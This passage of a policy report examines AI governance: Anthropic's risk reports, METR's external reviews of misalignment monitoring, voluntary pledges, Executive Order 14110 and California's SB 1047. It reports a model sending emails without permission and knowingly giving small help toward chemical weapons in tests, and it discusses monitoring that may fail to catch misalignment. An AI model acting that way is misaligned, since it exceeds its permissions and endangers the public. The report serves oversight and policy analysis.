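Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, later listed the new policy among his reasons for doubting Anthropic. Amodei answered with a list of costly precautions Anthropic had taken, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at hacking, in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Its filters against biological weapons also block legitimate biologists, and rivals use this to win customers.

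These are real sacrifices, and they show that a company can make large ones without having promised to. They are a weaker answer to the critics because Anthropic chose each precaution itself, which gives an outsider little basis for predicting whether it would make the much larger sacrifice of halting its best model while a rival caught up.

In the same month, Anthropic kept a promise that was awkward to fulfill but far less burdensome than a pause. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it had committed to writing reports on the risk of sabotage by future frontier models, and on February 11 it published one for Opus 4.6. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the report disclosed that the model had sent emails without permission and, in tests, had knowingly given small amounts of help toward chemical weapons. Anthropic judged the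 overall risk "very low but not negligible".

### What an invited reviewer can find out

Anthropic's new policy made the risk reports more important, and the company said it would work toward having outsiders review them. It turned to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Taking no payment avoids the most obvious conflict of interest for an auditor, but METR still depends on companies for access.

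METR's first review of these reports concerned the risk that Anthropic's models could automate research and development. Anthropic had concluded in February that the catastrophic risk was very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic then planned changes to its report, and METR (2026) updated its review to account for them.

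The October 2026 review dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on the claims that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably prevent most of the remaining misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

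In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An argument that rests on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve.

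METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could test whether the company's argument followed from its evidence, but had little chance of finding evidence that the company had missed or omitted. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

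METR had much more access for a second study, with about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again found that catastrophic risk had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had judged for itself whether it had crossed the threshold, although it had a commercial interest in the answer, and METR was less sure after seeing the company's data.

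The greater access came with heavy redactions, which covered some of the findings that had most influenced METR. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own conclusions depended on them, so readers know that important evidence is missing but can't judge it.

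Anthropic has since loosened its control. In October it began giving six METR staff members nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The company can still end the arrangement, and METR cannot delay a release.

Even with better access, until there are shared standards, an auditor could confirm that a company followed its policy without knowing whether the policy is good enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled scientific way to measure the risk. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish new evidence, so that other scientists can check their judgment and competitors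 can copy methods that work.

### The case for pledges

Voluntary commitments came much faster than laws. The first seven companies signed on to the White House commitments more than two years before California enacted SB 53, and they agreed to start immediately. The Seoul commitments also included companies in China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which American legislatures could not easily have bound.

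Pledges also helped spread a common set of practices. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's first comparison of company policies, covered three. All three provided for testing before release, during training and afterward, and all set conditions for halting. By the end of 2025, at least twelve frameworks had been published, and SB 53 had made publishing one compulsory for large developers. Lawmakers could require a document that companies already knew how to write, which probably lowered both the cost of the law and resistance to it. The Seoul commitments contributed to this spread, although the earliest policies predate them.

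The freedom to revise a pledge has legitimate uses too. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and biological weapons between its February and August 2026 risk reports, a pace few legislatures could match. But the same freedom let Anthropic drop its commitment to pause and let OpenAI make its safeguards depend on a rival's behavior. A company could, for example, have an outside body approve changes, so that it can correct a mistaken threshold without keeping the right to abandon the commitment behind it.

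Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. They recommend that future pledges specify what counts as keeping them, fit each company's role in the industry and require regular public reports. Those changes would make broken promises easier to detect but would not add a penalty for breaking them. The companies that signed in 2023 intended their promises to last until regulation replaced them, but no federal statute has done so, and the White House Accord of 2026 again relies on voluntary promises.

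## Executive Order 14110: reporting duties without a new statute, 2023 to 2025

On October 30, 2023, about three months after the first seven companies made their promises to the White House, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made some AI reporting compulsory. The order ran to nearly 20,000 words, and only two earlier executive orders were longer, according to Chilson's (2024) testimony to a House subcommittee, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the text gave instructions to federal agencies on subjects from hiring to health care. Section 4.2 contained all the compulsory demands on AI developers.

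### What developers had to report

The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's full text in the Federal Register, defines this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards against misuse.

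Nobody can apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet, so the order set temporary compute thresholds. The main threshold was 10^26 operations, and the one for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was 10^23. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots, and the main threshold would have missed nearly all of them.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed. Reaching it would take about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the speed cited in Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*. The Commerce Secretary could change any of these thresholds without asking Congress.

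A developer above the threshold had to disclose its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers. It had to say who owned and held the model's weights and how it secured them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests and what it had done in response. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for those tests. Until that guidance was ready, a developer had to report the results of any red-team tests it had run covering biological weapons, hacking, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

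A developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons therefore had no results to report, which gave companies a reason not to test. Coglianese and Lazer found the same problem in some planning laws. Twenty state attorneys general read the order as requiring tests as well as reports, but its text does not clearly require testing.

For cloud computing, the order used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. Biden relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign hacking. In his message to Congress, published by the U.S. House of Representatives as *House Document 118-75*, Biden explained that American cloud companies would have to keep records and report on foreign customers, including those who used the companies'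 computers to train large models. The order only told the Commerce Department to propose the necessary regulations.

### Instructions to agencies and advice to companies

Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), counted 136 tasks for agencies in the order, including 17 reports, 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. For instance, agencies had to assess how AI could endanger critical infrastructure, and the White House budget office wrote rules for how agencies used and bought AI. Chilson was one of the order's sharpest critics, but he accepted that a president could tell agencies to gather information and manage their own AI. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulators such as the FTC, so Biden could only encourage them to act.

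NIST had 270 days to publish voluntary guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, writing secure software and red-teaming. Chilson warned that such guidance can gain legal force later, because the FTC often points to published best practices when it accuses a company of acting unfairly. A court could also use NIST's testing standards to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

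### What the Commerce Department collected

According to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in January 2024 that the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to collect this information. On January 26, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had finished every task due within 90 days, including a draft of the cloud rule.

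By October 2024, companies had reported their red-team results, training plans and large clusters to the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year* (2024). The Defense Production Act generally bars officials from publishing such reports, so outsiders cannot tell how complete they were or whether anyone in government acted on them.

The survey was a single request, so to get regular reports the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a developer would have to notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any follow-up.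 A developer with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. Biological models would get a separate survey.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with the rule. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. Nearly every model then in use had been trained with less compute than the 10^26 threshold, so the rule would mainly have applied to the next generation. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in November, and the department did not finish it before Biden left office.

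Government testing of AI models was voluntary for companies and developed separately from the reporting duties. The administration set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023. By fall 2024 the institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and begun testing their major new models before release. A national security memorandum in October 2024 made the institute the center of the government's work on testing advanced models, but Congress had not given it any power over developers.

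### What the order could not do

Section 4.2 of the order set no safety standard and gave no official the power to stop a release. For example, if a developer's tests showed that its new model could break into power companies' networks, the developer had to report the result and describe any safeguards it had added. If it had added none, it could say so and release the model the next day without violating the order.

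The government could punish developers only for failing to report. The Defense Production Act carries criminal penalties for noncompliance (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*), but a developer that truthfully described a dangerous model had complied.

The Defense Production Act lets the federal government check a developer's answers by inspecting its records and premises and taking sworn testimony. These powers are much stronger than California's under SB 53, which relies mostly on what developers and whistleblowers disclose. If Congress had added a safety standard, officials would already have had most of the powers needed to check whether developers met it.

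### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Presidents mostly use the Defense Production Act to make suppliers fill government orders first or to pay for new production capacity. Chilson argued that section 4.2 did neither. He said it required confidential documents from companies that might have no government contract and, if anything, discouraged production by adding burdens for large models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said at the same hearing that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head", according to the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). The twenty attorneys general also told the Commerce Department that the act allowed it to promote production, not to regulate a new technology.

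Critics also objected to using emergency powers. "There's not a national emergency" on AI, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). Nancy Mace, who chaired the House hearing, said AI was not going away, so the new powers had no natural end. She also repeated a warning that a federal file on America's leading AI developers and their computers would give foreign hackers a list of targets.

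The order cited the Defense Production Act as its authority but did not name a provision, as the law firm Covington pointed out in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). The Commerce Department did not give its full legal argument until its 2024 proposal, which relied on section 705 of the act. That section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense.

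The department reasoned that makers of tanks, satellites and security software increasingly build AI into their products, so the government needs to know which models American companies are developing. It also needs to know whether those models are safe, because the military cannot depend on a model that fails unpredictably or that an enemy can hack. On this reading, a safety test is part of measuring supply. The language the department quoted from section 705 also does not mention an emergency, which weakens that objection.

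This argument is convincing for a survey of who is training what and how they protect the weights, but less so for tests of whether a terrorist could use a model to make a biological weapon. The department said the defense industry had to prepare for enemies using AI in this way, but the government could use the same reasoning to demand reports on almost any dangerous product. Quarterly reports with no end date also look more like regulation than an industry study does. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative group, urged the department in October 2024 to withdraw the rule as a misuse of the act.

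No court decided the question before the order ended. Judges might have been skeptical, since the Supreme Court has grown wary of agencies that claim large powers from ambiguous statutes, a concern behind its major questions doctrine. It later used that doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs, as Rozenshtein recounts. But Biden's order only required companies to report information, a much smaller claim of power than controlling production.

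Both parties also habitually stretch the act, according to *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably meant Title I, which can compel companies to accept contracts and is far more coercive than the reporting power Biden used. Biden's order had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act did not cover AI at all.

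### Revocation and Executive Order 14179

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which canceled many of Biden's actions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Agencies had to grant every available exemption until those changes were final. The order is less than two pages long and puts no safety or reporting duties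 on developers.

| Part of Biden's program | Legal force in January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on models and clusters | Compulsory for developers and cluster owners | The duty ended |
| Quarterly reporting rule | None, since it was only a proposal | It never took effect |
| Rules on agencies' use and purchase of AI | Binding on agencies | Trump ordered revisions within 60 days |
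| AI Safety Institute | No power over developers | It continued under a new name, CAISI |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary | The companies later renegotiated them |

The only compulsory requirements for developers ended, but the voluntary testing grew. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Next Web noted that the arrangement still had no statutory basis and did not let the government block a release.

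That doesn't prove that voluntary programs last longer. Republicans had attacked the reporting duty for a year, while the testing program gave the new administration expertise it wanted and imposed no requirements on companies that did not volunteer.

### An order compared with a statute

Executive Order 14110 lasted just under 15 months, and its compulsory reporting ended less than a year after the first survey. Trump could not have ended the same duties so quickly if Congress had written them into a statute. He would have needed both houses to repeal it, and a minority in the Senate could probably have blocked repeal. His administration could have declined to enforce the statute, but companies would still have been required to report, and a later administration could have penalized them for not doing so.

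A finished regulation would have been harder to revoke than the order but easier to repeal than a statute. The Commerce Department would normally have had to propose a repeal, take public comments and give reasons that a court could review. But Congress can cancel a recent regulation by simple majority under the Congressional Review Act, and a rule from Biden's last months in office would have been easy to cancel this way.

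The order's great advantage was speed, as the government sent its first demands to developers within three months. Chilson cites a count of 78 AI bills before Congress in March 2024, but no bill setting safety rules for frontier developers became law before Biden left office. Without the order, the government probably would not have received even the year of reports that it did.

The Defense Production Act authority behind the order has also outlasted it. Trump has kept using the act for other purposes, including in a determination on expanding oil production and refining, which Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) summarizes. He had not invoked it against AI companies by July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The Commerce Department's authority to survey industry under the act comes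 from a 2012 order that the revocation did not affect. As long as Congress keeps renewing the act, a future president could send developers the same questions without a new AI law.

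## SB 1047: the standards in the bill

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California on February 7, 2024. The bill would have prohibited companies from releasing a dangerous model, whereas President Biden's executive order let them release one as long as they reported the danger. Both houses passed the bill in late August, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29 (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

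The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) sets duties for developers of the largest models, auditors who check those developers, and operators of large computing clusters.

### Models in scope

Until 2027, the bill covers a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The developer estimates the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. Wiener deliberately set the threshold above every known model. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), he told the committee that the largest models so far had used about 10^25 operations and showed warning signs, so it was prudent to test anything much larger.

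The cost test becomes more important as computing gets cheaper. Nvidia A100 chips running at full speed need about 88 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. If they rented for less than about $1.14 an hour each, the run would cost under $100 million and the model would fall outside the bill. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute threshold every year, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

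Drafts before June 2024 also covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee found this unclear because the draft did not say who would choose the benchmarks. Wiener dropped the clause and added the $100 million test, which made it much easier for a developer to tell whether the bill covered its model. But the dropped clause was the only part of the definition that could have accounted for improvements in training methods. It might have covered some of the Claude models released in 2026, most of which Anthropic says it trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

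The bill sets a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. A company that fine-tunes a covered model becomes the developer of a new covered model if it uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spends more than $10 million on them. A startup that spends $2 million adapting another company's published model weights to draft contracts would therefore have no duties under the bill. The original developer must have considered, before training, how others might modify its model.

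In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee a model would remain safe after extensive further training by other people. A model's behavior can start to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

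The bill calls a modified copy a "covered model derivative" and usually holds the original developer responsible for it. But the definition seems to contain a drafting error. It includes copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million, so, read literally, it leaves out copies fine-tuned for $10 million or less, which are likely to be the most common. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* more sensibly treats the original developer as responsible for those too.

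### Critical harm

The developer's duties are meant to prevent "critical harm" that a covered model or derivative causes or "materially enables". The bill lists four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it
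- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

The bill does not define mass casualties, and the last category leaves a court to decide what is comparable. SB 53 later replaced both with fixed numbers and a closed list.

The bill does not hold a developer responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. An earlier draft counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model. The Assembly committee objected that this test might exempt a stabbing spree by a robot, since the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife.

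The word "ordinary" narrows the final exclusion. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, gives the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into a method for releasing a bioweapon. The harm would count, even though an expert could have found every paper.

The developer's actions must also have caused or materially enabled the harm. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the August text, judges would probably ask whether the attacker could have done the damage anyway.

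### Duties before training

A developer's first duties apply before it starts training a covered model. It must have reasonable cybersecurity to prevent theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model, including by sophisticated, well-resourced attackers.

The developer must also be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which means stopping the training run and every copy and derivative of the model that the developer controls. Before doing so, the developer must consider whether a sudden stop could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a hospital network or power grid that depends on the model.

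The bill does not say how to build the shutdown capability. The Assembly committee explained that a developer could put it in the hardware that runs the model rather than in the model itself. The duty does not cover copies that other people have downloaded and run on their own machines, because the developer does not control them. A developer could therefore publish a model's weights without breaking the shutdown rule, but the rule would give no protection once a dangerous model's weights were public.

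Under SB 1047, the developer decides in advance when it would shut a model down and writes those conditions into its safety and security protocol. State officials cannot order a shutdown themselves, but the developer must follow its protocol as written, so ignoring one of the conditions would violate the bill. A developer could make a violation less likely by choosing very narrow conditions, although a court could treat a weak protocol as evidence of carelessness.

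The bill's central requirement is the protocol, which must set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care. It must identify a procedure for testing for critical harm and explain how the tests deal with later modifications, including the possibility that someone uses the model to help build another dangerous model. It must be specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer has followed it. Many of the safety frameworks that companies later published under the Seoul commitments would probably have failed that last requirement.

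The developer must make senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol. It must also publish a copy, redacting only what it reasonably needs to in order to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General can ask for the full version. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text.

This is management-based regulation with a legal standard behind it, so the state can argue that following the plan was not enough.

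### Duties before use or release

A second set of duties applies before the developer uses the model for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, or makes it available to others. A company that used a new model to write the company's own software would therefore have these duties even if it never released the model.

The developer first assesses whether the model is reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It keeps records of its tests and results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. It must take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards and to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that people can trace the model's actions back to the model.

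If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains, the developer may not use or release the model. Earlier drafts required developers to "refrain" from release. The Assembly committee thought this might only require a company to try not to release the model, so it replaced the wording with a clear prohibition. Those drafts also required developers to refrain from training a model that posed such a risk, but the final bill does not ban training.

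### What reasonable care means for a release

Reasonable care is a standard for conduct, so a developer can meet it and still cause harm. The bill lists four considerations that are "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compares with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks.

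Suppose a developer finds that its model refuses to help make dangerous viruses, but that a few hours of fine-tuning removes the refusals. If the developer offers the model only through its own servers, adds filters and does not let customers fine-tune it, a court could well find that it took reasonable care. Publishing the weights would be harder to defend, because the developer would know that anyone could remove the refusals and that it could not recall the copies. The developer might still succeed in defending that choice if its tests showed that the model gave attackers little real help with the refusals removed.

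Comparing developers with one another encourages each to keep up with the most careful, because a company that falls behind is easier to sue. But the comparison could also protect developers if the whole industry has poor practices, which is presumably why it is not conclusive.

The ban on release is worded differently from the duty of care, and the text does not settle whether a developer would violate the ban if it tested thoroughly but missed a danger that nobody could have been expected to find. The developer would have taken reasonable care, but the ban depends on whether there "is an unreasonable risk", without mentioning what the developer knew. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. A judge would probably consider what a reasonable developer could have known.

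California law already makes people liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Brookings concludes that SB 1047 largely clarified what this duty means for frontier developers. That describes the standard fairly, but negligence cases usually begin after someone is hurt, whereas the bill would have required plans, tests and audits beforehand. The resulting records would have made it much easier to prove later what a developer knew.

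### Audits, statements and incident reports

The bill would have required developers to review their protocols and safeguards every year after release and, starting in 2026, to hire an independent auditor annually. The auditor would get access to unredacted material, assess the company's compliance and internal controls, and list any violations. The company would publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and give the Attorney General the full one on request. Companies would choose and pay their own auditors, but the Government Operations Agency would write binding rules to protect the auditors' independence.

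The chief technology officer or someone more senior must sign a statement of compliance every year and within 30 days of a model's first use or release. The statement must assess what critical harms the model could cause and how likely the company's own protocol is to fail to prevent them. The officer must also describe what they read and which tests they relied on when checking compliance, which would make it difficult to claim ignorance later.

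The developer must tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about a safety incident that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm. The incident might be a theft of model weights, a critical failure of safety controls, misuse of the model, or the model acting without a user's request. The 72 hours start once the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, even if the incident is unconfirmed.

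### Computing clusters and whistleblowers

SB 1047 also regulates companies that rent out computers. Its definition of a computing cluster uses the same speed as Biden's order, 10^20 operations per second. When a customer uses enough computing to train a covered model, the operator must find out who the customer is, how it is paying and whether it intends to train such a model. The operator must also repeat the check if the customer comes back, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the computers the customer is using to train or run models. These checks apply to all customers, not just the foreign ones covered by Biden's planned cloud rule.

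Employees can take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and their employer may not stop or punish them. The protection extends to contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is violating its duties or that a model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An employee who reports such a risk is protected even if the model is too small for the bill to cover and the company has broken no law.

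Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting process, update the person who raised a concern every month, and share reports each quarter with directors not implicated in them. These requirements would have helped with the state's hardest problem, learning that a developer had skipped a test when nothing had gone wrong.

### Penalties and lawsuits

The Attorney General can bring a civil suit for any violation of the bill, but large fines apply only to violations in 2026 or later that cause death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that pose an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum fine is 10% of the market cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. For a model with $200 million of training compute, these limits are $20 million and $60 million.

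| Hypothetical conduct with the $200 million model | Maximum fine based on compute | Other possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The developer skips an annual audit, with no harm or imminent danger | None | An injunction |
| The developer skips its pre-release assessment, and this leads to a $5 million theft | $20 million | Damages and an injunction |
| After that, it ignores its own safeguards and someone is injured | $60 million | Damages and an injunction |
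| In a first violation, it releases a model that is an imminent threat, but nobody has suffered harm yet | $20 million | An injunction |

A violation can lead to a fine even if the harm it causes is not a critical harm. In the table's second case, a $5 million theft is enough, although it is 1% of the $500 million in the definition of critical harm. The state would still have to prove that the violation caused the theft.

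Some commentators read these provisions too narrowly. According to Brookings, the Attorney General could sue only when critical harm had happened or was imminent. Mowshowitz writes in his guide that fines depend on critical harm, but notes that the state could otherwise seek an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop. The enrolled text lists injunctions as a separate remedy and does not require harm for them. Calvin notes that California courts generally grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the Attorney General could go to court before an accident but would need strong evidence.

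The fine alone would often have been too small to change a company's decision. If a security test costs $20 million and skipping it carries a 10% chance of a $20 million fine, the expected fine is only $2 million. Damages, which a company would owe only after someone had suffered harm, could matter much more. A 10% chance of owing $500 million in damages has an expected cost of $50 million, and the bill also allowed punitive damages.

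Other violations carry fines even when they cause no harm. A cluster operator that fails to check a customer can owe up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, up to a total of $10 million for related violations. Auditors also face fines for breaking the audit rules. Oddly, a cloud company could be fined for failing to check a customer, while a developer that refused to hire an auditor might owe nothing.

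Under the bill, companies can't use contracts to pass their liability to customers. If a developer has unreasonably structured its business to avoid liability, a court can also hold its affiliates responsible.

### From safety determinations to reasonable care

The legislature changed the bill substantially in seven months, mostly in ways that reduced developers' legal risk. The table compares the April 8 draft, the June version with the Assembly committee's amendments, and the final text.

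| | April | June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or meet further duties | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Criminal liability | Perjury for false certifications | Perjury for false certifications | No new criminal liability |
| Basis of largest fines | Development cost, excluding labor | Training compute cost | Training compute cost, only with harm or imminent danger |
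| Outside audits | As appropriate | Certificate needed before release from 2028 | Annual report from 2026 |
| Oversight | New regulator in the Department of Technology | Regulator under a five-member board | Existing agency, with a nine-member board approving its rules |

The California Legislature's April 8 draft required each developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination" for its model. A developer could make one by reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, even after experts had modified it, or by showing that the model would be less capable than one already known to be safe. The determination exempted the model from most of the bill's other duties.

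Claiming the exemption carried a serious legal risk because the developer had to certify its determination under penalty of perjury. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the required certainty was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". An honest mistake was not a crime, and the draft protected a developer that reported a good-faith error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. But a developer that ignored foreseeable risks in making its determination got no protection, and could be violating all the duties it thought it had avoided.

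On April 16 the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", which was more accurate but did not change a developer's exposure. The June 5 draft reduced that exposure by requiring "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability. Under the draft, this did not mean full or practical certainty, so a developer could rely on good evidence without ruling out every possibility. Basing fines on compute also lowered them. If the model with $200 million in compute had cost another $100 million in data and equipment, the maximum first fine would have fallen from $30 million to $20 million.

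Later in June the Assembly committee removed the exemption, and Wiener accepted this at the hearing, according to a transcript from CalMatters. The committee agreed with critics that developers could not test a model before it existed. The change eliminated a sworn prediction that could turn out to be false, but it also meant that every covered model needed a safety protocol and a risk assessment, even if its developer was confident that it was harmless.

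In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. This shifted the test from whether a developer had enough evidence that its model was safe to how the developer had behaved, so a careful company whose model later proved dangerous would have had a better defense. Courts had long experience applying reasonable care, but they had never used it to decide how much testing a frontier model needs.

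The August amendments also removed the perjury penalty. An officer who lied in a compliance statement could still be liable under existing laws on false documents. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly.

The August change that mattered most for developers' finances limited the large fines to cases of harm or imminent danger. The April draft had allowed fines for any violation and required harm or imminent danger only for injunctions. The final bill left injunctions to the ordinary rules, so a developer that skipped its audit without causing harm or imminent danger risked a court order instead of a fine of many millions. Brookings reports that Anthropic had asked for limits on lawsuits over poor safety practices that had not yet led to harm.

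### From a regulator to a board

The original bill would have created a Frontier Model Division within California's Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' certifications, accredited auditors, charged fees and advised the governor on AI emergencies. It could issue only "guidance", but the April draft required developers who had not made a positive safety determination to implement all applicable guidance. Safety protocols also had to meet any further criteria the division set. In practice, the division could have created new legal duties without another vote by the legislature.

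The Assembly committee gave the division more power in June. The division could now change the compute thresholds by regulation, and from 2028 developers would need a certificate from an auditor it had accredited before releasing a covered model. The committee denied that the bill created a state licensing system, but refusing a certificate would have blocked a release just as refusing a license would. The committee also added a five-member board, with seats for industry, academia and the open-source community, to supervise the division's use of these powers.

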